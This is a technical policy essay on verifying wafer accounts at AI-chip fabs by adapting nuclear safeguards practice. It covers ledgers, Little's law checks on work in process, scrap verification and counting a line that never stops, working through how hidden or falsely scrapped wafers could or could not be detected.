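The account keeps separate ledgers because the same blank wafer can be used in several ways. A product wafer is meant for sale. An engineering wafer is part of a lot run to develop or correct a process or design. A non-product wafer is used to test, condition or fill a machine. If the account had only one total, an operator could make AI chips from blanks declared for testing machines without changing that total.

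The next table fills in the balance sheet for one month. The figures for product wafers come from the example fab, whose line holds 88,200 wafers at any time. (By Little's law, that number is the rate of wafer starts multiplied by the cycle time.) The other figures are round numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic clear.

| Ledger | Opening | From outside | From other ledgers | To other ledgers | Off the site or destroyed | Closing |
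|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | 40,000 | 37,000 | 0 | 37,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Product wafers | 88,200 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 88,200 |
| Engineering wafers | 2,500 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Non-product wafers | 12,000 | 0 | 6,200 | 6,200 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Finished wafers | 5,000 | 0 | 29,100 | 0 | 29,100 | 5,000 |
| Scrap store | 8,000 | 0 | 7,900 | 0 | 7,900 | 8,000 |
| Whole site | 155,700 | 37,000 | 74,200 | 74,200 | 37,000 | 155,700 |

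The row for product wafers is the heart of the account. The fab starts 30,000 during the month, finishes 28,800 and scraps 1,200:

88,200 + 30,000 − 28,800 − 1,200 = 88,200

If a count at the end of the month finds 88,200 wafers on the line, the number of unaccounted-for wafers is zero.

The other rows follow the same pattern. The 37,000 blanks that leave the store become 30,000 product wafers, 1,000 engineering wafers and 6,000 non-product wafers. Of the engineering wafers that leave their ledger, 300 are finished, 500 go to the scrap store, and 200 become non-product wafers because they are still good enough to test a machine. Every transfer appears twice, once as a decrease and once as an increase, so the two transfer columns must have equal totals. To change one entry, an operator would also have to change the matching one.

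Most of the fab's own transactions have a counterpart in the IAEA's system. Splitting and merging lots corresponds to "rebatching", which changes the name or structure of a batch without changing the total. Moving a wafer from the engineering ledger to the non-product ledger resembles a category change, which nuclear operators record when they blend or enrich uranium. The nearest equivalent of a bonus is an "accidental gain", the entry for material that turns up unexpectedly. Nuclear operators must already identify the earlier entry that each correction changes, and a fab's software would need the same rule.

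The fab's MES can produce an itemized book inventory at any moment, an advantage over many nuclear plants, which attempt this only under a demanding system called near-real-time accountancy. A physical inventory is harder to take because the line never stops and about 1,000 wafers start every day. Inspectors would have to fix the exact time the count applies to, or legitimate wafer movements during the count would look like gains and losses.

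### Mistakes, thefts and hidden lots

The table below shows how six events would affect the account for product wafers. In every row, the fab reports 30,000 starts.

| Event | Recorded as finished | Recorded as scrap | Book inventory | Physical inventory | Unaccounted-for wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is correct | 28,800 | 1,200 | 88,200 | 88,200 | 0 |
| A clerk enters a finished lot of 23 as 25 | 28,802 | 1,200 | 88,198 | 88,200 | −2 |
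| Someone takes a recorded lot of 25 off the line | 28,800 | 1,200 | 88,200 | 88,175 | 25 |
| Someone takes the lot and records it as scrap | 28,800 | 1,225 | 88,175 | 88,175 | 0 |
| An unrecorded lot of 25 is on the line during the count | 28,800 | 1,200 | 88,200 | 88,225 | −25 |
| An unrecorded lot of 25 leaves before the count | 28,800 | 1,200 | 88,200 | 88,200 | 0 |

The clerk's mistake leaves the line with two more wafers than its ledger shows. The ledger for the store of finished wafers shows 5,002, but only 5,000 are on the shelves. Since the two gaps are equal and opposite, the error probably occurred where wafers pass from the line to the store. A single ledger for the whole site would miss the mistake because the gaps would cancel. Avenhaus and Jaech found that smaller areas do not help to detect slow losses, but their result concerns measurement error, and a good item account has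 almost none. A fab can therefore use many small ledgers with little disadvantage.

The wafer codes would settle this. If the lot were K731.0, which lost one wafer to breakage and one to a scratch, the two extra finished wafers would be numbers 4 and 22. The scrap ledger already lists both. A wafer can't be both scrap and a finished product, so the software could flag the conflict before anyone counted the wafers.

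If a thief takes a recorded lot of 25 wafers without changing the records, the count will come up 25 short. Recording the lot as scrap makes the product ledger balance, but the scrap store will then be 25 wafers short. The scrap store has its own ledger so that a count there can reveal the shortage.

The last row is the most serious. Suppose the operator buys 25 blanks without recording the delivery, starts them without an entry, finishes them and sends them out through an unwatched door. In truth, the fab has started 30,025 wafers and 28,825 have left the line as finished. The extra 25 belong in both the increases and the decreases, so leaving them out of both changes nothing:

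Actual: 88,200 + 30,025 − 28,825 − 1,200 = 88,200

Declared: 88,200 + 30,000 − 28,800 − 1,200 = 88,200

The result would be the same if the hidden lots contained 25,000 wafers. A balance can show whether the declared figures agree with one another and with the count, but it cannot detect wafers that are left out of every declared figure and absent during the count. A uranium balance would likewise miss material that enters and leaves a plant unrecorded.

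A single hidden lot is likely to escape detection if counts are rare. If it started the day after an annual count, it would finish in three months and be gone nine months before the next. A steady diversion is harder to conceal. An operator who hides 1% of starts always has hidden wafers at every stage of production, about 882 in total if they take as long and fail as often as declared wafers. The operator would have to remove or disguise about 35 carriers before every count. The operator also needs an unrecorded source of blank wafers, because a count of the declared store would find 25 missing for every hidden lot supplied from it.

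When a count finds a gap at an item facility, the strict response is to investigate every wafer. An existing US rule for another part of an AI chip is more lenient (Federal Register, 2024). It covers certain exports of high-bandwidth memory to packaging plants in China and some other countries. For some of these plants, the finished chips must go back to the exporter, who has to confirm that they contain as many memory units as were sent. If the difference exceeds 1%, the exporter must resolve it before shipping anything more to the plant or designer involved. An exporter who cannot resolve it has 60 days to report to the US government the quantities sent and returned, and the steps taken.

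This rule requires a small item account with a threshold, which shows that a government has been willing to ask chip companies for one. The threshold would be too loose for wafers under a strict agreement. On 100,000 memory stacks, a gap of 1% is 1,000 stacks, enough for 125 processors that use eight each. The rule may leave a margin because packaging destroys some units. A fab loses wafers too, but its account has a separate entry for them, so the account needs no general allowance.

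### Where should the boundary lie?

An account that looks honest can be meaningless if its boundary is in the wrong place. If the account begins where blank wafers enter the production line, the operator can keep undeclared blanks next door. Starting at the loading dock includes those blanks and allows a comparison with the supplier's reported deliveries. At the other end, the boundary should include any building where the operator stores or tests finished wafers, and the laboratories that cut wafers apart to look for defects.

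In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) describe two fabs belonging to SMIC, China's largest foundry. A bridge joins the buildings, and an automated overhead track on it can carry wafers between them. They argue that, for production purposes, this makes one continuous cleanroom and effectively one fab. American export rules treated the buildings separately. One was on a list of restricted companies and worked on advanced logic for AI chips, while the other could import many machines because it ran only older processes.

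The separation followed from guidance in *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), in which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that each building was a separate facility, even on a shared campus. If one building held both a restricted and an unrestricted production line, the controls would cover the whole building, but two buildings connected by a track would not automatically count as one. Suppliers had to take care that their machines were only for the unrestricted side.

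Patel and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the two fabs share nothing over the bridge. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on the track's ability to move wafers, not on a record of which wafers have crossed. A measurement point on the bridge would provide that record. The record matters more for a wafer account than for export controls, because export controls mainly concern where machines go.

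To see why, imagine that the example fab has a neighbor that makes older chips, and that the agreement covers only the example fab. Each month the neighbor starts 300 AI wafers and labels them as an older product. The wafers cross the bridge for the steps that only the example fab's machines can perform, then return to the neighbor for the rest. The example fab truthfully reports that it started 30,000 wafers, finished 28,800 and scrapped 1,200. Its account omits the 300 AI wafers because they neither started nor finished there. If each spends ten days in total in the example fab, about 100 are inside at any time, enough to fill four of its more than 3,500 carriers.

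Such a building doesn't meet the IAEA's definition of a material balance area, because nobody can determine every transfer across its boundary. Inspectors could put a scanner on the bridge and record each crossing as a shipment from one fab and a receipt by the other. They could also draw a single boundary around both fabs. The 300 wafers would then have to appear as starts somewhere, although an operator could still label them as older chips. It would be better to do both, using the outer boundary to count the total and the scanner to show which wafers used the advanced machines.

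American rules have moved toward the single boundary. Under the same Federal Register rule, published a little over a month after the SemiAnalysis report, suppliers are to treat a physical connection to an advanced fab, such as a bridge or tunnel, as a warning sign. The two buildings count as one facility unless BIS issues an opinion confirming that the fab does not produce advanced-node chips.

Patel and colleagues also describe a company called Pengjin, which was building a cleanroom across the street from a restricted maker of advanced logic. Pengjin was free to import most machines. Even without a bridge, a van could carry wafers between two such buildings. Inspectors would therefore need to watch every exit large enough for a wafer carrier, and the agreement would have to cover nearby fabs with useful machines, even if they have different owners.

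Companies will object that inspectors could learn trade secrets. Nuclear safeguards partly address this problem by letting a state ask the IAEA to create a special balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves it. In a fab, inspectors could count the wafers going into and coming out of a row of secret machines without learning the recipe. This works only if the area has no exits where wafers go uncounted and is small enough that few wafers are inside at once.

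### How could a fab prove that scrap is scrap?

Scrap is the easiest cover for diverted wafers, and it is also a weak point in nuclear accounts. The IAEA's expected error is 4% for a separate store of scrap and 25% for a store of waste, compared with 1% or less for every type of processing plant on its list. In nuclear accounting, scrap is rejected material that the operator can recycle, while waste is no longer usable or is impractical to recover. A fab's scrapped wafers are closer to waste, provided that nobody can finish them somewhere else.

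The IAEA has separate accounting entries for material that leaves the inventory other than as a product, and a fab could copy them. A "measured discard" is material that the operator has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of so that it has no further nuclear use. "Retained waste" stays at the plant and under safeguards but no longer counts as part of the inventory. "Other loss" covers accidents and theft. The IAEA has to determine that waste meets certain technical conditions before safeguards on it can end, so the operator's declaration that it is useless isn't enough. Similarly, a fab should be able to move a wafer to the scrap store on its own authority, but only inspectors should be able to approve its removal.

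Scrapped wafers that are still whole could be handled simply. A sorter would scan each wafer's code, software would record why it was scrapped and the last step it completed, and the wafer would go into a sealed container. Inspectors would periodically check the codes against the ledger and watch a machine crush the wafers. The example fab scraps about 280 product wafers a week, enough to fill eleven or twelve carriers, so a weekly session would be manageable. Many firms would want the wafers destroyed anyway because they carry customers' designs.

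Inspectors may not need to check every wafer. Pillay describes how nuclear inspectors divide stored items into groups with similar characteristics and check a random sample from each. Suppose the operator adds 300 false scrap entries to a month's 1,200 genuine ones, which raises the apparent scrap rate from 4% to 5% and makes one entry in five false. If inspectors pick 14 entries at random and ask to see the wafers, they have about a 96% chance of choosing at least one that isn't there. If the operator adds only a single lot of 25, inspectors need to sample nearly 140 of the 1,225 entries for a 95% chance of finding a missing wafer. A sorter could check that many in a few hours, and scanning the whole store would remove the doubt.

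The sample should include more of the wafers that were nearly finished when they were scrapped. These may need only a few more steps that an older fab can perform, while a wafer scrapped after a tenth of its steps is of little use without another advanced fab. Some nearly finished wafers will also carry working dies. A scratch can ruin ten dies and leave fifty intact, so a thief could still get usable chips from a wafer that isn't worth selling.

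Broken wafers would have to be accounted for in bulk, by weight, rather than individually. The code on the back of a wafer is only a few millimeters long, so at most a few fragments of a shattered wafer will carry any of it. The fab would have to keep all the pieces and weigh them. A standard 300 mm wafer is 775 micrometers thick and weighs about 128 grams, so 25 broken wafers should produce 3.2 kg of fragments. If 240 of the 1,200 wafers scrapped each month shattered and 2% of their silicon was lost as dust, the account would be short by the weight of about five wafers, which is small compared with the 300 in a 1% diversion.

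Weighing the fragments would not be enough, because an operator could break blank wafers and present the pieces as the remains of finished ones. But blanks are bare silicon, while a partly processed wafer has layers of patterned metal and insulator. Inspectors could check whether the layers on a few fragments match the step at which the ledger records the break. To fool them, the operator would have to break a wafer that had gone through roughly the same processing, and that wafer would either need its own ledger entry or have to be hidden too.

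Large accidents, such as one that ruins 3,600 wafers at once, need stricter treatment. The fab will want to clear the wafers and restart the line, but they fill only 144 carriers, so it can store them until inspectors have scanned the codes and examined a sample for the damage the operator describes. If the operator says the wafers were too dangerous to keep, or that a contractor has already taken them, inspectors should record them as unaccounted for.

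## Can Little's law expose a false declaration?

A wafer balance has a weakness that careful counting may not cure. Suppose that the operator of the example fab was already hiding 300 starts a month when inspectors first arrived. Their opening count would include about 882 hidden wafers, and so would their closing count. If they counted the wafers without checking each code, the declared figures would explain the month perfectly:

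89,082 + 30,000 − 28,800 − 1,200 = 89,082

Yet the line is slightly too full. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month, needs three months to finish one and scraps 4% halfway should have 88,200 on the line. That figure comes from Little's law, a theorem that John Little of MIT published in 1961. It connects three averages:

average work in process = average start rate × average time in the fab

Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has between 40,000 and 50,000 on the line, or 45,000 on average. Dividing 45,000 by 1,000 gives an average time in the fab of 45 days. Any two of these averages determine the third, so inspectors could multiply the declared daily starts by the declared average cycle time to predict how many wafers they should find on the line.

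### Why the law holds

FabTime explains the law with an example about trains. One train a week leaves San Francisco for New York, and the trip takes three weeks. From the third week on, there are always three trains on the route, because one arrives whenever another leaves. If the company switches to daily trains and the crowded track slows the trip to five weeks, the number on the route rises to 35 (7 trains a week × 5 weeks).

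The law also holds when wafers move less regularly, as they do in real fabs. Suppose that four wafers pass through a tiny fab in ten days, staying for two, three, five and six days. Their stays add up to 16 wafer-days. Counting the wafers in the fab at every moment of the ten days would give the same total, which is an average of 1.6 wafers. Multiplying the start rate of 0.4 wafers a day by the average stay of four days also gives 1.6. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives the physical reason that an item in a queue is also waiting. Each moment it spends there adds equally to the count and to the waiting time. The order of the wafers, the number of machines and the unevenness of the starts make no difference.

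Little and Graves note that the law doesn't need to be tested on the factory floor because it is a theorem. If a fab's figures break it, either a figure is wrong or the fab doesn't meet the law's conditions.

The tiny fab was empty at the beginning and end of the ten days, so every stay fell entirely within the period. A real fab is never empty, but Little and Graves explain that the law is still a good approximation over a long enough period if all the items that enter eventually leave, the number inside is about the same at the end as at the beginning, and the average age of the items inside is not rising or falling.

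The condition about age is easy to overlook. Little and Graves illustrate it with a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week, which suggests that a doll stays for 50 weeks. But one in ten replacement dolls has a mauve hat, which customers dislike. After five years, about half the stock is mauve and hardly ever sells, while the other dolls sell in much less than 50 weeks. A fab could have the same problem with lots that engineers put on hold and forget. These lots take up space on the line but never appear among the cycle times of finished lots, so the line would look too full even though nobody was hiding anything.

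Little also proved a version that is exact over any period, without these conditions. It treats wafers already in the fab at the start as arrivals and counts only the time each wafer spends in the fab during the period. *Mean Flowtime and Inventory in Production Systems*, a 2004 paper on the same problem, likewise offers a "precise reconciliation" of inventory and time over a fixed interval. However, the averages no longer have their everyday meaning. In one month at the example fab, the 88,200 wafers already there and the 30,000 new ones make 118,200 arrivals. Their average time inside during that month is 88,200 ÷ 118,200, or about 0.75 months, which is of little use for checking a declared cycle time of three months.

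### How the law differs from the balance

The balance sheet requires starts to equal finished wafers plus scrap plus any change in work in process. This holds exactly over any period, whether the fab is expanding, shutting down or running steadily. But it doesn't include how long wafers spend in the fab, so it can show how much the work in process should have changed but not how large it should be. If wafers took five months instead of three, the example fab would hold 147,000 of them, and its monthly accounts would still balance.

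Little's law relates the number of wafers on the line to the rate at which they pass through and the time they take. It can therefore help expose an operator who has understated starts, finished wafers and scrap in the same proportion. The declared figures would still balance, but there would be too many wafers on the line for the declared flow. To apply it, inspectors have to know how long wafers really take to get through the line, which is much harder to establish than how many are on it.

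### Wafers that leave early

Scrap reduces the number of wafers a line should hold, because a wafer scrapped halfway spends only half the usual time there. FabTime describes a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a week and takes four weeks to finish one. If the average stay is 3.5 weeks once scrapped wafers are included, the line should hold 17,500 wafers, rather than the 20,000 that a four-week stay would give. The example exaggerates the effect for clarity. If all the scrapped wafers left at the midpoint, the fab would have to scrap a quarter of its starts to lower the average that far.

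In a later newsletter, FabTime (2020) gave a formula for fabs whose scrap occurs evenly along the line, or entirely at the midpoint:

work in process = start rate × cycle time of finished wafers × (1 + line yield) / 2

The example fab's line yield is 96%, so the last factor is 0.98 and the average stay is 2.94 months. Adding up the two groups of wafers gives the same answer:

0.96 × 3 + 0.04 × 1.5 = 2.94 months

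30,000 × 2.94 = 88,200 wafers

An inspector who forgot scrap would expect 90,000 wafers, which is 1,800 too many. Multiplying the 28,800 wafers finished each month by three gives 86,400, which is 1,800 too few. Either error is twice the size of the hidden run.

The stage at which the fab scraps wafers also matters. If it scrapped the 4% three-quarters of the way through, the average stay would be 2.97 months and the line would hold 89,100 wafers, 900 more than before. FabTime thinks the exact form of the correction is likely to matter only when yields are fairly low. That is good advice for a manager, but inspectors looking for a 1% discrepancy would need to know the step at which the fab scrapped each wafer.

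### An excuse of 0.9 days

Dividing the 882 hidden wafers by 30,000 starts a month gives 0.029 months, or about 0.9 days. The operator could therefore explain the whole excess by saying that the 90-day process has recently been taking 0.9 days longer.

Nobody knows how long a lot will take until it finishes, so inspectors can't know the current cycle time, and a real slowdown could mislead them. The most recently finished lots started three months ago, and the lots now on the line may be moving faster or slower than those did. Inspectors who rely on last quarter's average, or on an estimate of how long the process should take, can't rule out a one-day change in cycle time.

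Estimates of how long the process should take are not very accurate. In *Empirical Evaluation of a Queueing Network Model for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues modeled a Hewlett-Packard research fab using more than 400 inputs, including how often each type of lot visited each machine. The model's predictions came within about 10% of the fab's performance. This was better than the researchers expected and accurate enough to help engineers design fabs. At the example fab, though, a 10% error would be nine days, ten times the delay that would explain the hidden run.

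### How much do cycle times vary?

Some of the most detailed published evidence comes from a Bosch plant in Reutlingen, Germany, which makes sensors on 200 mm wafers. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (Manafzadeh Dizbin, 2020) analyzed the plant's 2018 records of about 16,300 production lots. Most lots took between 15 and 120 days. Some of this range reflects differences between products, so the thesis sorted them into six groups with similar routes. The table below gives each group's times in days, from fastest to slowest.

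| Product group | Average time on machines | Average time waiting | Average total | Standard deviation of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 23.7 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 34.5 | 46.8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 18.7 | 40.9 | 59.5 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 47.1 | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 58.7 | 79.8 | 14.2 |

Even within a group, the standard deviation of cycle times is between 7 and 15 days. Lots in every group spend most of their cycle time waiting, and how long they wait depends on breakdowns, priorities and whatever else is in the queue. Manafzadeh Dizbin also tried to predict the cycle times of individual lots from their routes and the state of the fab. The best methods were off by about 6.5 days on average.

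These figures describe single lots, but Little's law uses averages, which vary less. The example fab starts 1,200 lots a month. If their cycle times varied independently with a standard deviation of 14 days, like those of Bosch's slowest group, the monthly average would have a standard error of 14 ÷ √1,200, or 0.4 days. The 0.9-day shift would then be just large enough to notice.

The lots' cycle times don't vary independently. Manafzadeh Dizbin found that a lot's cycle time was correlated with those of the three lots released before it, as one would expect when a broken machine delays everything queuing for it, and that the correlation returned about every 50 lots, or roughly once a day. If 1,200 correlated lots provided only as much information as 300 independent ones, the standard error would double to 0.8 days, nearly the size of the signal. The factor of four is a guess. The thesis reports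 the spread among lots over the year, but inspectors would most need to know how far the fab's average drifted from month to month. A fab that makes one mature product might be much steadier than a sensor plant with 216 types of part.

Starts also vary, and the Bosch plant released an average of 46.1 lots a day with a standard deviation of 6.85. If daily starts were independent, total starts over three months would vary by about 1.6%. An inspector who multiplied the annual average start rate by a perfectly known cycle time could easily be wrong by more than 1%. Using the actual starts from the previous three months would remove most of this error.

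### Ordinary changes that look like hidden wafers

Rust, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, wrote in the 2008 paper *Using Little's Law to Estimate Cycle Time and Cost*, "Arguably a fab is not in steady state." Bottlenecks move from one machine to another, and managers change the product mix and the priorities. Rust still considered the law useful for estimating how a change in starts, stock or cycle time would affect the others, as long as users remembered that it describes long-run behavior. The next table shows how small a change at the example fab would produce a difference about as large as the hidden run.

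| Change | Effect on the number of wafers on the line |
|---|---|
| Starts have been growing by 1% a month | About 870 fewer than the latest starts imply |
| 1.6% of starts switch from a 24-day product to an 80-day one | About 900 more |
| An extra 2% of lots get priority and finish in half the time | About 900 fewer |
| An extra 1% of lots spend three months on hold | About 900 more |
| Scrap occurs three-quarters of the way through instead of halfway | 900 more |

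A ramp-up, when a fab is increasing its starts, is the most troublesome of these because it could conceal a diversion. If starts have risen by 300 a month to reach 30,000, the older wafers on the line come from months with fewer starts, so the line holds only about 87,330 wafers. A hidden run of 1% would raise the total to about 88,200, which is what an inspector would get by multiplying the latest month's starts by 2.94.

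The figures for the product mix use the fastest and slowest groups at Bosch, whose average cycle times differ by 56 days. A fab that makes only advanced processors would probably have a narrower range, so its mix would have to change more to have the same effect. New products can also slow the old ones. *Reducing Cycle Time at an IBM Wafer Fabrication Facility* reports that cycle time at a San Jose plant, which made magnetic heads for disk drives, lengthened as the plant made more kinds of product.

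Priority lots, which fabs call hot lots, finish sooner, but the lots they overtake wait longer. The 900 wafers in the table reflect only the time that hot lots save, so the net change would be smaller.

At the Hewlett-Packard fab, where engineers often stopped lots to inspect them, Chen and colleagues found that holds lasted from minutes to months and took up about 35% of the lots' time. The records date from 1983 to 1985 and come from a research fab, so this share is a poor guide to a modern production line. But in 2020 FabTime still warned users of Little's law to check that their cycle times include hold time. An operator could understate the cycle time by leaving out holds, even if everything else in the declaration were true.

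A dishonest operator could also hide wafers by concealing an improvement in cycle time. Wang's *Cycle time reduction through wafer starts control* describes trials at an Intel fab in Massachusetts, where planners chose the number of starts by comparing the work in process with a target from Little's law. The fab's cycle time stayed lower and became less variable while production rose. If the example fab shortened its cycle time by 0.9 days in the same way, but its operator kept reporting the old figure, the line would have room for 882 hidden wafers and the total would look exactly right. However, a fab with steadier cycle times is easier to check, and inspectors could reasonably ask for the planning targets as well as the results.

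### Which lies would the law catch?

The table below compares the monthly balance with Little's law. The fab declares 30,000 starts in every row. Any hidden wafers have been running since before the first count. Inspectors count all the wafers on the line but don't match their codes to the records.

| What the operator does | Result of the monthly balance | Result of Little's law |
|---|---|---|
| Reports everything correctly | Agrees | Agrees |
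| Hides 300 starts but reports those wafers when they finish or become scrap | 300 too many on the line | 882 too many on the line |
| Leaves the 300 wafers out of starts, finished wafers and scrap | Agrees | 882 too many on the line |
| Does the same, and adds 0.9 days to the reported cycle time | Agrees | Agrees |
| Leaves the 300 wafers out of all the figures and removes them before each count | Agrees | Agrees |
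| Reports 300 good finished wafers a month as scrapped at the last step | Agrees | Agrees |

An operator who alters only the starts will fail both tests. The balance is more useful in this case because it is exact and its discrepancy grows by 300 wafers every month, while the excess under Little's law stays at 882. The law's main contribution is to detect hidden wafers that the operator has left out of all the declared flows, which the balance cannot detect. This works only if the wafers are there when inspectors count.

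The other lies pass both tests. Unannounced counts would make it much harder to remove the hidden wafers in time, and a check of the scrap store would expose the false scrap. If the operator recorded the 300 wafers as scrap halfway through but kept processing them, the number of wafers on the line would exceed the Little's law prediction by about 450, because the line would still hold wafers that the records listed as scrapped.

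The operator can add the 0.9 days to the cycle time only in the records. Actually delaying the declared lots by that much would put about 900 more declared wafers on the line, on top of the 882 hidden ones, and the count would still be 882 too high. To hide the excess, the operator would have to change the recorded start or finish times of thousands of lots and make them agree with the machines' logs. Falsifying the time of a wafer start is therefore not much easier than falsifying the start itself.

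### Ways to sharpen the check

Inspectors could apply the law to each product separately, because Little proved that it holds for each class of item even when the classes share machines. Suppose that 3,000 of the example fab's 30,000 monthly starts are AI wafers. The line should then hold 8,820 of them. If it also holds 882 hidden ones, the excess is 10%, and the operator would have to claim that AI wafers had slowed down by nearly nine days, which is much less plausible than a slowdown of 0.9 days. The method fails if inspectors have to rely on the operator's labels, because the operator could label the hidden wafers as phone processors. They would then add only about 1% to a group of 79,380.

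Dividing the line into stages makes a short burst of hidden production easier to detect. If the operator started 900 hidden wafers in one week and no more for several months, the total number of wafers in the line would rise by about 1%. If inspectors divided the process into ten stages of nine days, each would normally hold around 8,800 wafers, and the hidden group would raise the count in one or two stages at a time by up to 10% as it moved through the line. Stages offer no such advantage against a steady hidden run, which adds 1% to each of them.

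Checking a single group of machines can also give results sooner than waiting three months for lots to finish. In an example from FabTime, the number of wafers at one group of machines peaked on April 6, and the time wafers took to get through it peaked on April 8. If a queue grew but the recorded times did not rise within a few days, inspectors would have a reason to look at what was in the queue.

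Averaging over more months reduces random error, but by less than the number of counts suggests. Suppose that ordinary fluctuations make the law's prediction wrong by 2%, or about 1,760 wafers, in a typical month. Twelve independent counts would reduce the error of the average to about 510. But two-thirds of the wafers on the line in one month are still there the next, so monthly errors overlap. If twelve counts reduce the error only as much as four independent ones would, the error is about 880, as large as the hidden run. The paper *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* recommends calculating a confidence interval by dividing the record into batches and measuring how much their averages differ. For a fab with a three-month cycle, the batches should probably be at least three months long.

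Averaging also cannot remove the effect of a lasting change, such as a new process with more steps. Even with averaging, inspectors might need two or three years to become confident about a 1% excess, and by then the hidden run would have used 7,200 to 10,800 wafers.

A better remedy is to measure the times directly. For a factory that is never empty, Little and Graves suggest ignoring the items already inside and following a group of new ones. Inspectors could record the codes of some lots at the start and note when each one finishes or is scrapped. If the times have a standard deviation of 14 days, a sample of 100 lots would give an average accurate to about 1.4 days, which is too rough. Reducing the error to 0.3 days would take about 2,200 lots, even if their times varied independently. That is nearly two months of starts, so it would be simpler to install scanners at both ends of the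 line and time every lot.

Inspectors can also get an up-to-date estimate of the cycle time from the number of wafer moves a day, where a move is one wafer passing through one step. FabTime describes a fab with 8,000 wafers on the line and 32,000 moves a day. Each wafer advances four steps a day on average, so a 400-step process should take 100 days. If the example fab's process had 900 steps, its 88,200 wafers would make 882,000 moves a day and take 90 days. If the wafer count included another 882 hidden wafers whose moves were not declared, the same calculation would give 90.9 days. Inspectors could compare this result with the times from the scanners, but they would have to leave out rework moves.

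Inspectors could also work backward from the count to a cycle time. *Estimating Average Production Intervals Using Inventory Measurements*, an earlier paper on factories where nobody can observe every item's progress, adapts the law for this purpose. Its method allows for partial yields, changing lot sizes, and split and recombined lots, all of which occur in fabs. For the example fab with its hidden run, the count would imply an average stay of 2.97 months instead of 2.94.

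Inspectors who have complete lot histories don't need the averages. They can compare the book inventory with the wafers on the line one code at a time. They would find 882 wafers with no entry, which a change in cycle time could not explain. Little's law is therefore most useful when inspectors have only totals, perhaps because the operator regards lot histories as trade secrets. Even then, an excess of 1% would justify asking for the histories of particular lots but would not prove that the operator had lied.

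## Can inspectors count wafers in a fab that never stops?

The balance sheet and Little's law both depend on a count of the wafers on the line. To avoid relying on the operator's number, inspectors have to go into the fab and find the wafers. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades, but many nuclear plants stop for the count, while a fab runs day and night and its wafers keep moving as inspectors count them.

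### How a nuclear plant takes stock

In nuclear accounting, the operator first counts the material, a step called physical inventory taking, and inspectors then verify the result. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) describes the operator's part. For separate items such as fuel assemblies, staff check each item's identity number and any seal on it, and confirm that it is where the records place it. They measure loose material unless it has stayed under seal since it was last measured. The people who count should be independent of those responsible for the material, and nobody should count alone. Colored stickers show which items the team has already counted. The team should also check that containers marked as empty are empty.

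The operator then gives inspectors an itemized list, with a total for each location. Inspectors can start checking it the next day, according to the IAEA's accounting handbook. IAEA guidance describes a full verification about once a year at factories that make nuclear fuel, with shorter inspections in between.

Plants usually stop for the count because a moving item can be missed or counted twice. They also stop so that staff can clean as much loose material as possible out of the equipment, though the IAEA's handbook allows a complete clean-out, a partial one or none. A shutdown also lets staff reach and calibrate equipment that is inaccessible during production.

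### Counting a plant that is running

Stopping a plant to count its inventory is expensive, and nuclear specialists were already looking for alternatives in the 1970s. *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants* (Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley, 1979) pointed out that conventional accounting at large plants is limited by both the nature of the process and the economics of production, and proposed adding near-real-time accounting. Under the IAEA's definition, the operator keeps detailed data on every item and inventory change and makes them available to inspectors almost immediately. If nobody can measure what is inside a piece of equipment, the operator estimates it and states the uncertainty. Inspectors can then draw up a material balance much more often than once a year. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, an IAEA paper, reports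 that the agency has used the method in such plants since late 1990.

Inspectors can separately check the estimate of material inside equipment. *Safeguarding a reprocessing plant with the method of cumulated flux* suggests adding up everything that has entered and left the process, and comparing the declared contents each day with what the plant's design implies. This is similar to applying Little's law to a fab.

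Inspectors can also count one part of a plant at a time. Cuypers, Franklin and Argentesi (1980), in *Near Real Time Accountancy and Euratom Safeguards*, combined a sequence of partial inventories with real-time accounts, and concluded that under certain conditions this allows independent verification without a total shutdown. In a fab, this would require a record of everything that moves between the counted and uncounted parts. Otherwise an overhead vehicle could bring a hidden carrier into a bay that inspectors had just counted.

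Nuclear reactors are another useful precedent because they hold separate items, as fabs do, and may run for 18 months between refuelings. If a reactor doesn't open during a calendar year, inspectors check the fuel outside the core against the operator's list and rely on a seal for the fuel inside. They verify the core the next time the reactor opens. Inspectors could likewise wait to check wafers inside a machine, though for hours instead of months.

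A fab doesn't need the clean-out, which is the slowest part of a nuclear inventory, because wafers don't stick to the inside of pipes as nuclear material does. Inspectors still have to account for wafers that are moving or out of sight.

### Where the wafers are

The example fab's 88,200 wafers would fill 3,528 carriers if every carrier were full. The table shows one plausible distribution at a given moment. The figures are invented, but they reflect how lots spend most of their time waiting.

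| Place | Carriers' worth of wafers | How inspectors could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Automated storage units and overhead shelves | 2,400 | Have the system deliver chosen carriers |
| Overhead vehicles | 150 | Wait for the delivery |
| Loading ports of machines that take one wafer at a time | 700 | Wait for the last wafer to return to its carrier |
| Furnaces and cleaning baths that take several lots together | 200 | Watch the machine unload |
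| Manual racks and engineers' benches | 78 | Walk there with a handheld reader |

About 5,000 wafers, enough to fill 200 carriers, are in furnaces and baths while their carriers are empty. If each of the 700 machines in the third row has taken five wafers out of a carrier, another 3,500 are in its chambers or on its robot arms. Nearly a tenth of the wafers on the line would then be inside machines, where no camera or carrier reader can detect them.

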